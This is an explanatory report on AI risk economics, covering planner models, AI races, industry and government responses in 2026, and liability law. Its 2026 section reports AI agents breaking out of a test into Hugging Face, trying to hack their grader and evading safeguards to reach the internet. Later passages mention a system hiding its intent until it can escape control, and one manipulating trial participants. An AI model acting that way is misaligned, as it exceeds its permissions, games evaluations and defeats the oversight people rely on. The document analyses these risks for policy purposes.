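If AI makes everyone much richer, people might become less willing to risk what they have. Economists have studied this mostly by asking what a benevolent planner would do for society.

The planner in the model by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, decides how long to use an AI that makes everyone 10% richer each year but might kill everyone. The planner continues as long as

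value of a year of life < growth rate / annual risk of extinction

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. In the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000, so the multiple is roughly 6. If the annual risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 10, and the planner uses the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the risk is 2%, the right-hand side is 5, and the planner never starts.

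How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount to her wellbeing, however rich she is. Above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit that no amount of money can exceed. The results for an annual risk of 1% are very different:

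| Risk aversion | Years of AI use | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With a coefficient of 2, an average American's wellbeing is 6 on Jones's scale, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. The planner therefore wouldn't accept a one-off extinction risk above 7.1%, even for an AI that made everyone infinitely rich at once. The limit is this low partly because ordinary growth would eventually bring people much of the same benefit.

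Richer people should accept less risk, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. By Jones's formula, with a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes twice the American average would accept an annual risk of at most 0.8% in return for 10% growth, while someone who consumes half the average would accept up to 4%. A government that followed its citizens' wishes would therefore take more risk in a poor country than in a rich one.

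Longer lives are an important exception. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable one-off risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%, again with a coefficient of 2. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does, so they can compensate for a much larger chance of losing everything.

Jones says he made up the annual risks. His model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. In it, a 10% chance that everyone dies counts as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would think that 10% chance much worse, since it could end humanity.

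Stopping technological progress is safe in Jones's model, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that it isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists. A world that made no progress and faced a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year would have a 63% chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. Growth can reduce the risk by producing safer technology and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

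An earlier draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), gives an example in which technology grows 2% a year and risk aversion is 1.5. In this example, the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.1% today, rises for about 25 years and then falls as a richer society gives up more consumption for safety. Civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in all technologies at once would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because it would skip ten dangerous years.

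The last result is a weak argument for racing to build AI, because it applies to a balanced acceleration of all technologies. In a counterexample from the same draft, dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and this can turn a chance of survival into certain catastrophe. Racing looks more like the counterexample, since it sacrifices some safety to speed up AI. According to the draft, faster growth could raise or lower the total risk when the danger comes from introducing new technologies rather than from having them.

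### What changes when an actor bears only part of the loss

Both models assume a planner who counts everyone. Jones's formula still works for an actor who counts the same share of the deaths as of the growth, because the number of people cancels out. But an actor who counts all of the growth and only a tenth of the deaths would behave as if the annual risk were ten times lower. With a 2% risk and a coefficient of 2, the planner would never start, but this actor would use the AI for about 20 years before becoming rich enough to stop, accepting a 33% chance of extinction.

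Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives a similar result. The equations in the 2024 draft imply that an actor that counted only a tenth of the value of civilisation's future would, once it had begun to spend on safety, accept roughly six times as much annual risk as one that counted all of it, with the level of technology and other things equal.

A company that maximises its expected value may never become more cautious as it grows. Its second trillion dollars is worth as much to it as its first, so it would accept any annual risk below 10% in return for 10% growth, whether it was worth $1tn or $15tn. The very valuable company in the earlier example held back because racing offered it little growth, and its wealth alone would not have made it do so.

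States are in between. A government that cares about its citizens' welfare should find the extra income from racing less tempting as they get richer. But wealth doesn't make conquest easier to accept, so leaders who fear a rival's victory may still race even if extra income has no value to them. This resembles Jones's exception for longer lives, since survival is worth as much to a rich country as to a poor one.

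*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), an unfinished student draft, extends Jones's planner model to a race between two teams. In the main example, risk aversion is 1, the annual existential risk from using AI is 1%, and the loser ends up with 70% of the winner's consumption. A leader that is far enough ahead can follow the planner's policy of using AI for 40 years and still win, with a 67% chance of survival. With half the necessary lead, it has to use AI for 139 years to discourage the follower, and the chance of survival falls to about 25%.

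Wealth eventually ends the race in this model, because each team comes to have too much to lose. A poorer follower races harder, and Currie doubts that the promise of shared growth would persuade China to hold back. The result also depends heavily on how badly the winner treats the loser. If the loser kept only a tenth of the winner's consumption instead of 70%, the leader would, by the same formula, use AI for more than a thousand years, and almost nobody could expect to survive.

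## What did developers and governments do in 2026 as the risks became visible?

Nobody can yet check figures like Currie's against a real race. But the danger from AI became much easier to see in 2026, so how companies and governments reacted that year is a rough test of the theory.

In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) left a cybersecurity test to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Anthropic later disclosed that four of its models had got into other organisations' computers during tests, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, another OpenAI model evaded its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*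 (2026).

### Calls for a slowdown

That summer, employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi writes that many people became far more alarmed as details of the Hugging Face attack came out.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers had little to learn from the weak models of the time. He thought they could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Within six to twelve months, he wrote, a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic was worth more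 than that when it listed, so its shareholders also had reason to fear such an attack.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments helping where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

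Altman agreed and Musk expressed support, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already proposed an industry-wide body to test frontier models, as Siegler noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that companies should police themselves without needing anyone's permission or a cartel. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than they had in September by calling for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

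Most of these proposals would restrain a company only if its rivals were restrained too. Anthropic had already moved in that direction in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change makes sense if a company without a lead can do little to reduce the total risk, but it also means the pledge no longer applies when the race is closest.

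thezvi found the same position in Anthropic's October prospectus: the company would accept evaluators by itself, but the rest of the slowdown had to cover the whole industry. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI, which is the very process Amodei wants to slow down.

### What the companies gave up by themselves

A company loses little by calling for caution. Giving up time or sales while its rivals carry on is better evidence that it is sincere, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did this to some extent.

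OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of that month. After the September breach, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). But OpenAI released Astra 6.2 in November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, so it gave up one release and a few weeks of sales.

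Anthropic withheld its Mythos models from the general public for about four months in the first half of the year. Amodei said the company probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. In August it halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

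Anthropic spent $8.9bn on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that went on serving paying customers, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). The other $6.5bn went on training, research and free users, at about $250m a week. Six weeks of that spending is about $1.5bn, but a six-week pause in pretraining would cost less, because pretraining is only part of the total and the company could use the computers for something else. The greater harm would be to its position in the race. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are so close together.

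Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post still argues that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its listing. Its head of product management for research said that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing".

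Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable successors. It continues the research with its older models, so it loses only the new model's advantage for those two weeks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

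Having evaluators inside the companies should make cheating harder, but the promise to give them the same access as employees has proved difficult to keep. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, both companies have let evaluators in without giving them everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. In November METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so its rivals still can't see how fast it is improving its models or why.

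### What governments did

In September, President Trump dismissed new guardrails, saying all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). The companies promised internal controls and outside reviews. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but it has no legal force and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

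Five days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The report is therefore due around 1 February 2027. Clayton had already rejected a pause and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

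"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal. He added that being first would help the United States deal with AI's risks, especially those from its adversaries. He seems to think that a rival's victory would do great harm and that the world is safer if America wins, which is the belief behind Tan's "saviour premium".

Yet the same administration was more cautious than Anthropic in June. Two days after Anthropic released Fable to the public, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could bypass the model's safeguards. Cai and Haslett (2026), relying on anonymous officials, report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that the administration spent a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, then imposed export controls that forced it to do so. In August, the White House was also planning to vet frontier models before their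 release.

Other governments have different powers over frontier developers:

| Government | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Since August 2026, the European Commission can inspect models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | It can act only on models offered in the EU |
| California | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Fines of at most $1m per violation |
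| New York | Similar duties from 1 January 2027 | Fines of at most $3m, even for repeat violations |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute tests models | It needs companies' cooperation and can't block a release |
| China | Companies must register generative AI services and assess their security before offering them to the public | The rules mostly concern content and users, not the pace of development |

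The largest European fine for Anthropic would be about $1bn, based on its revenue of $35bn in the year to September, or less than 0.1% of its value at listing. Losing the European market would hurt the company much more. California's maximum fine equals about six and a half minutes of Anthropic's sales at the October rate.

The EU has the strongest formal powers and little chance of winning the race. This fits the theory, since Europe gives up less of the prize when its rules slow American companies. But it passed its AI Act in 2024, so those powers aren't a response to the events of 2026. California has many of the companies and taxes the income they generate, though it leaves military rivalry with China to Washington. It has still regulated the companies, but its demands are fairly cheap to meet, so they don't show that it would accept a slower pace.

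China has not visibly slowed down either. Its developers released flagship models that anyone can download nearly every month in 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and either could use it without giving up any lead it has. A few days later, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

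### Why did companies ask for a slowdown that Washington refused?

The companies may want to slow down but be unable to do it alone. If so, we would expect them to make small sacrifices by themselves, avoid large ones and ask for laws that apply to every company. Anthropic has done roughly this. Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and to let regulators block dangerous models. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

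A private agreement to slow down might also be illegal, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A company that slows down alone should expect its rivals to keep releasing models, as Google did with four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI fits this explanation less well, because Altman and Brockman did not say what part the government should play in enforcing their standards, and Brockman also backs Leading the Future, the political action committee that argues AI rules would help China.

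David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI adviser, argues that established companies want rules that keep out competitors. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in 2026 he compared proposals for pre-release model testing to the queues at an American driving-licence office. If he is right, we would expect Anthropic to favour rules that it can afford to follow but newcomers can't, and to seek protection from lawsuits and stricter state laws.

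The evidence for the accusation of regulatory capture is mixed. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, and he opposes weakening liability or broadly overriding state laws. But he would let a regulator decide which companies count as frontier, so a newcomer could face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state ones. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the public is watching this debate and mostly distrusts the industry.

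A third possibility is that the warnings help to sell shares by making AI sound powerful. If so, they should have become louder before Anthropic's listing and quieter afterwards. Amodei's first essay came two months before the listing, but his second came eleven days after it, and he had asked the US Senate for regulation in 2023. Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus, according to thezvi, although such a sales pitch would have mattered most there. OpenAI put off its share sale, citing safety. In September, it was unclear how the companies' promises to slow down would affect their planned listings, and the promises had unsettled some startup customers, as Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*.

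A slowdown itself might please investors, though. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that it would help the companies financially because each new model costs more than the last. OpenAI may spend $45bn more than it takes in this year, about 80% worse than earlier forecasts, according to a report cited by Világgazdaság. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of Amodei's second essay, but this is weak evidence that investors welcomed a slowdown, because index funds had to buy the shares that day and a broker began recommending them. Companies would want a slowdown to cover their rivals whether they wished to save money or sincerely feared a catastrophe, so their request for one doesn't show which motive is stronger.

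These three explanations don't show why Washington refused, unless officials believed the second or third. The fourth is that officials may worry more than the companies do about losing to China, or less about the risk. Officials who feared China most would restrain one company when that barely affected the American lead, but refuse to restrain all of them at once. That fits both the withdrawal of Fable in June and the refusal to slow the industry in September.

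In November, after share prices fell, Trump intervened to get Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, although members of Congress feared that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. Trump has staked his economic policy on growth in AI, according to WSOC-TV's *White House downplays security risk of Jensen Huang's affair*. Growth and share prices may therefore matter to him as much as military rivalry, and slower growth would hurt him politically even without competition from China.

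It is harder to tell whether officials underestimate the risk or accept it. Garekar reported that Trump's allies have called the warnings overblown, but people who want to race for other reasons would have a motive to believe that. The risk study that Sacks's advisory council is preparing for the Super Intelligence Force may help answer the question. If the council found a high risk and Trump still refused to slow down, underestimating the danger would no longer be a good explanation for his refusal. If it found a low risk, outsiders would have to judge whether it had looked hard enough, since Sacks had called such fears exaggerated long before the study began.

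The explanation that fits best is that companies can't slow down much alone and officials care more about winning, though the companies' financial motives may be real too. One year under one president can't show how states in general behave. American policy itself could soon change, because Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and take control in January, shortly before Clayton's report is due.

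## Would legal liability bring developers' incentives into line?

If existing laws can deal with harm from AI, as Clayton believes, nobody needs to negotiate a slowdown. Injured people would sue, courts would make developers pay damages, and developers would slow down whenever doing so cost less than the damages.

Liability puts a price on risk. A firm that would have to pay $100m for an accident should treat a 1% chance of it as a cost of $1m and spend up to that much to prevent it. No regulator has to tell the firm which precautions to take. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil calls this directness the key advantage of tort law, which governs compensation for injuries.

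### Paying for carelessness or paying for all harm

Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

Suppose a developer expects to earn $2m from releasing a model, before safety costs. Reasonable testing costs $1m and still leaves $2m of expected harm. Under a negligence rule, the developer tests the model, releases it and makes $1m, while the victims bear the remaining harm. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for that harm too and would expect to lose $1m, so it doesn't release the model.

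If nobody else benefits from the model, strict liability leads the developer to the right decision. But if customers would gain $5m beyond what they pay, society loses a net $4m because the developer holds back. Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep only about 2.2% of the value they create, so such losses could be common. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence liability partly for this reason. Weil would subsidise useful AI instead, but Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could target the subsidies well enough.

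Negligence has its own serious weakness, because claimants must prove that the developer skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented their injury (Weil, *Your AI Breaks It?*, 2024). If OpenAI ran all the standard tests and someone still got round a model's safeguards to run a huge scam, OpenAI probably wouldn't be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail.

Courts also tend to judge how someone carried out an activity rather than whether it was worth doing. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip justified the danger. Weil expects them to treat AI the same way, without asking whether a developer should have released a system that nobody fully understood. Since nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, a developer could follow every established practice and still cause a disaster without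 being negligent.

Ramakrishnan thinks a court could find that releasing a model despite a large remaining danger was itself negligent, because society doesn't tolerate dangerous AI the way it tolerates the ordinary risks of driving. He also wants courts to let a jury infer negligence when a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This would help claimants who can't identify the precaution a developer failed to take, but courts would first have to adopt the rule.

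Strict liability would need new law too. Courts have generally not applied it to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, but don't use them. Common activities don't usually count as abnormally dangerous either, and dangerous AI may become common.

### When the harm exceeds what the firm can pay

A judgment-proof firm ignores the part of the harm it can't pay for, and this affects the two rules differently. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5bn in assets could cause $200bn of harm, and can reduce the risk by adopting one of three safety regimes. The table adds the price of each regime to the developer's expected payments for harm or, in society's column, to the expected harm itself. It assumes that a court would clear a developer that adopted the advanced regime or a better one.

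| Safety regime | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total under strict liability | Developer's total under negligence | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $50m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $200m | $400m |

The developer chooses the basic regime under strict liability but the advanced one under negligence, where taking enough care frees it from all liability. Society would want the comprehensive regime, but if a court demanded it, the developer would do better to buy the basic one and risk losing its $5bn. The figures therefore don't support Ramakrishnan's view that negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime.

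### Charging for a catastrophe that hasn't happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation. He would therefore combine strict liability with punitive damages, which exceed what the claimant lost. Courts would award them when a smaller accident revealed that the developer had taken an uninsurable risk.

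Weil imagines an AI system that manages a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects, and the developer can afford to compensate them. But the deception also suggests that similar systems might deceive people on a far larger scale, and Weil would make the developer pay for that danger too.

A simple version of his formula is

punitive damages = N × C / T

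where N is the expected harm from the uninsurable risk, C is the compensation in this case, and T is the total compensation the developer should have expected to pay for accidents of this kind.

Suppose an accident does $10m of damage and shows that the developer ran a 1-in-10,000 risk of a $1tn loss. N, the expected loss from that risk, is then $100m. If the developer should have expected about one such accident, T, the expected damage from accidents of this kind, is $10m, and the court adds $100m to the $10m in compensation. If the accident had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, T is $1m and the court adds $1bn. The award has to be larger because nine times out of ten the developer would run the same risk and never face a lawsuit.

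Either way, the developer expects to pay $100m for the risk of catastrophe. If it were worth $20bn and faced only ordinary damages, it would expect to pay only $2m. It would then reject a $30m safety measure that removed the danger, but it would buy that measure under Weil's rule.

The formula also makes it harder for a developer to lower its punitive damages by preventing small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. If it prevents half of the small accidents, the punitive damages for each remaining one double. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* points out that the developer's total expected punitive damages stay the same unless it prevents all of the compensable accidents.

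In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that developers might eliminate the warning signs without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He would therefore set higher damages for accidents whose prevention also tends to prevent catastrophes, which would require courts to identify those accidents.

For punitive damages to work, near misses must also be common. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If a court could collect at most $250bn in one case, roughly Anthropic's cash after its listing, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would cover a loss of $250tn. Ten would cover only $2.5tn, a quarter of the harm from the epidemic in the earlier examples. The most dangerous systems may give the fewest warnings, since a system that understood its situation could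 behave well until it had a chance to escape human control.

Even after a clear warning, the size of the award could be close to guesswork. If a jury decided that July's attack on Hugging Face revealed a one-in-a-thousand risk of a $500bn loss, N would be $500m. If it put the risk at one in a million, N would be $500,000. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that such an indirect and noisy signal would make developers take more care.

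It also warns that the awards might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's award is ten times the compensation in the first version of the example and a hundred times in the second.

### Making rivals pay

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes shared residual liability. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Riskier firms would owe larger shares, perhaps based on their computing power and AI revenue.

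Suppose a developer worth $1.5tn causes $4tn of harm, leaving $2.5tn unpaid, and a rival owes a fifth of the shortfall, or $500bn. If the chance of this catastrophe is 1%, the rival expects to pay $5bn, so it has good reason to watch the careless developer or give it a better safety technique. Friedman hopes that developers would set up joint insurance and share research that would make all their systems safer.

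The careless developer, however, still loses at most $1.5tn. Its incentives improve only if its rivals can make it take more care. But Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld information even from outside evaluators to protect trade secrets, and they would presumably share less with competitors. A formula based on size could also fail to reward safety, because a developer that made its models much safer without shrinking would owe the same share. And a catastrophe would probably reduce the value of every AI company just when they had to pay, so some careful firms might go bankrupt too.

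### Tan's double liability

In Tan's game, ruin doesn't deter either state because each would suffer it whoever deployed AGI. Tan would break that symmetry by imposing a liability that falls only on the leader. With a prize that goes entirely to the winner, a liability of K in the event of ruin raises the value at which a state deploys to

(I + (1 − π)K) / π

where I is the cost of deployment and π is the chance that AGI is safe. With the earlier figures of $1tn and 80%, and a ruin that would cost each state $100tn, setting K at twice that cost raises the threshold from $1.25tn to $51.25tn. At that value, the expected benefit of deployment just covers its cost and the expected losses of both states.

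If AGI were worth $10tn, a smaller liability of $35tn would be enough to stop either state from deploying it. But Tan admits that no company or state could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and that a leader might still sacrifice its money if losing the race meant losing its independence.

He wants the money deposited before deployment, so that an authority can take it even if the leader later collapses. Under his formula, the leader pays only after ruin, but he also describes a deposit that the leader would forfeit by deploying AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Because that payment would be certain, $7tn would have the same effect as $35tn in the example. That is still far more than any AI company has in cash. A government could demand such a deposit from a company, but no authority could demand one from the United States or China.

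### When the threat of damages fails

The threat of damages for causing human extinction would not deter a developer, because no court could collect them afterwards. Defenders of liability reply that a court would never have to collect if the threat deterred the developer beforehand. But the threat can deter only a developer who believes that someone could carry it out.

Damages for near misses and deposits paid in advance avoid this problem. Tan adds that a developer can't tell in advance whether an unsafe AGI would cause a survivable disaster or human extinction, so fear of paying for a disaster should deter it from risking either. That is plausible where the same precautions prevent both, but it doesn't help with a system that causes no trouble until it is powerful enough to kill everyone.

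Damages can also come too late to deter. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in 1989. A jury awarded $5bn in punitive damages in 1994, and the Supreme Court cut the award to about $500m in 2008. A developer that expects to win the race to AGI within two years and become extraordinarily rich has little reason to worry about a judgment nineteen years away.

A large lawsuit might even make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan points out that a firm facing ruinous claims may gamble on a riskier project that could earn enough to save it. If the firm has $20bn in assets and already owes $50bn, its shareholders lose nothing more when the gamble fails.

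He worries most that liability would discourage developers from looking for dangers. A company that investigates whether its model can help make a biological weapon creates evidence that claimants could use against it. Governments depend heavily on developers for knowledge of these dangers, so discouraging this research could do serious harm. Ramakrishnan suggests higher damages for developers that didn't investigate, and personal liability for directors who didn't hire independent evaluators. An October 2026 opinion article on Common Dreams also proposes making managers and directors personally liable for a catastrophic failure. Their fortunes would cover very little of the cost of a $10tn epidemic, but the risk of losing everything they own might make them more careful.

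Causation can also be hard to prove. Suppose a criminal plans an attack with help from two companies' models, a model he downloaded for free and a textbook. Claimants would have to prove which of these made a difference. Some contributions are too indirect for any lawsuit. Weil's example is a developer whose published information helps others catch up, which may push the leaders to release their own models hastily. If one of those models then harms someone, the victim can't sue the developer that published the information.

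Compensating victims also doesn't remove the profit from beating a rival. In the earlier example of two developers planning a June release, one had reason to skip a month of tests even though it expected to pay for all the damage. A court would have had to charge it more than 1.3 times the harm to change its decision.

Foreign developers may also avoid paying damages. A claimant can win a case in an American court against a company whose assets are all in China and still receive nothing. Weil recommends treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but the United States and China would have to agree to one. Until then, strict rules in one country might encourage developers to move elsewhere.

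Liability has even less effect on states, which are often immune from lawsuits. Weil adds that officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss, so damages paid by taxpayers might not deter them anyway.

### Protection for developers that meet a standard

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers volunteer for oversight by private bodies that a government has authorised. To reward care, a developer that met a body's standards would receive a safe harbour, meaning protection from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models.

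Ball argues that AI changes too quickly for a central regulator to write good rules, whereas several private bodies could try different approaches and compete. These bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly. And a developer could see in advance what it had to do, instead of learning years later what a jury considered reasonable.

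But certifiers might compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but the government would still need enough expertise to recognise a lax certifier.

A safe harbour also gives a developer no financial reason to do more than the standard requires. If the developer in the table could gain complete protection with the basic regime, it would spend only $10m. If protection required the comprehensive regime, it wouldn't volunteer, because $200m is more than the $60m it would expect to pay without protection. A voluntary scheme can't induce a developer to spend more on safety than the protection is worth to it, and protection may not be worth much to a judgment-proof firm.

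### What the law says now

California came close to adopting a safe harbour. The bill, SB 813, came from the organisation Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). An earlier version, summarised by Plural Policy, would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified its model, unless the claimant proved otherwise.

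Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, and gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for recognising independent auditors. Developers don't have to hire one. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A good audit might therefore help a developer defend itself after a catastrophe, but it wouldn't block claims or limit damages. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has stopped defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

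An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, would give developers much more protection. They would not be liable for killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or doing at least $1bn of property damage, if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely careless would pay nothing, so the bill would remove the financial incentive to be careful where the harm is greatest. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

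Two US Senate bills from 2025 take opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs or missing warnings. That would make it easier to win a case after a catastrophe, but it wouldn't increase the developer's ability to pay damages. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some claims that arise when professionals such as doctors use their models to serve clients, provided the developers publish certain technical information. It would affect lawsuits over a wrong diagnosis much more than those over a pandemic.

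A federal law that overrode state law could have a larger effect, because most American tort law is state law. The White House's March 2026 framework asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If Congress extended that protection to private lawsuits, developers might owe nothing after a terrorist used their AI to start an epidemic, even if they had barely tried to prevent such misuse.

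The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software and AI. Claimants must show that a product was defective and caused their injury, but not that its maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link too hard to prove, a court can presume it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, claimants can sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative, which partly deals with the problem of foreign firms.

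The directive also stops countries from capping a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from one defect. Previously, they could set the cap as low as €70m. The change matters for a catastrophe, though the producer's assets still limit what victims can collect. Only individuals can claim, and they can't recover purely financial losses, so much of the cost of a cyberattack on banks or power companies would fall outside the directive.

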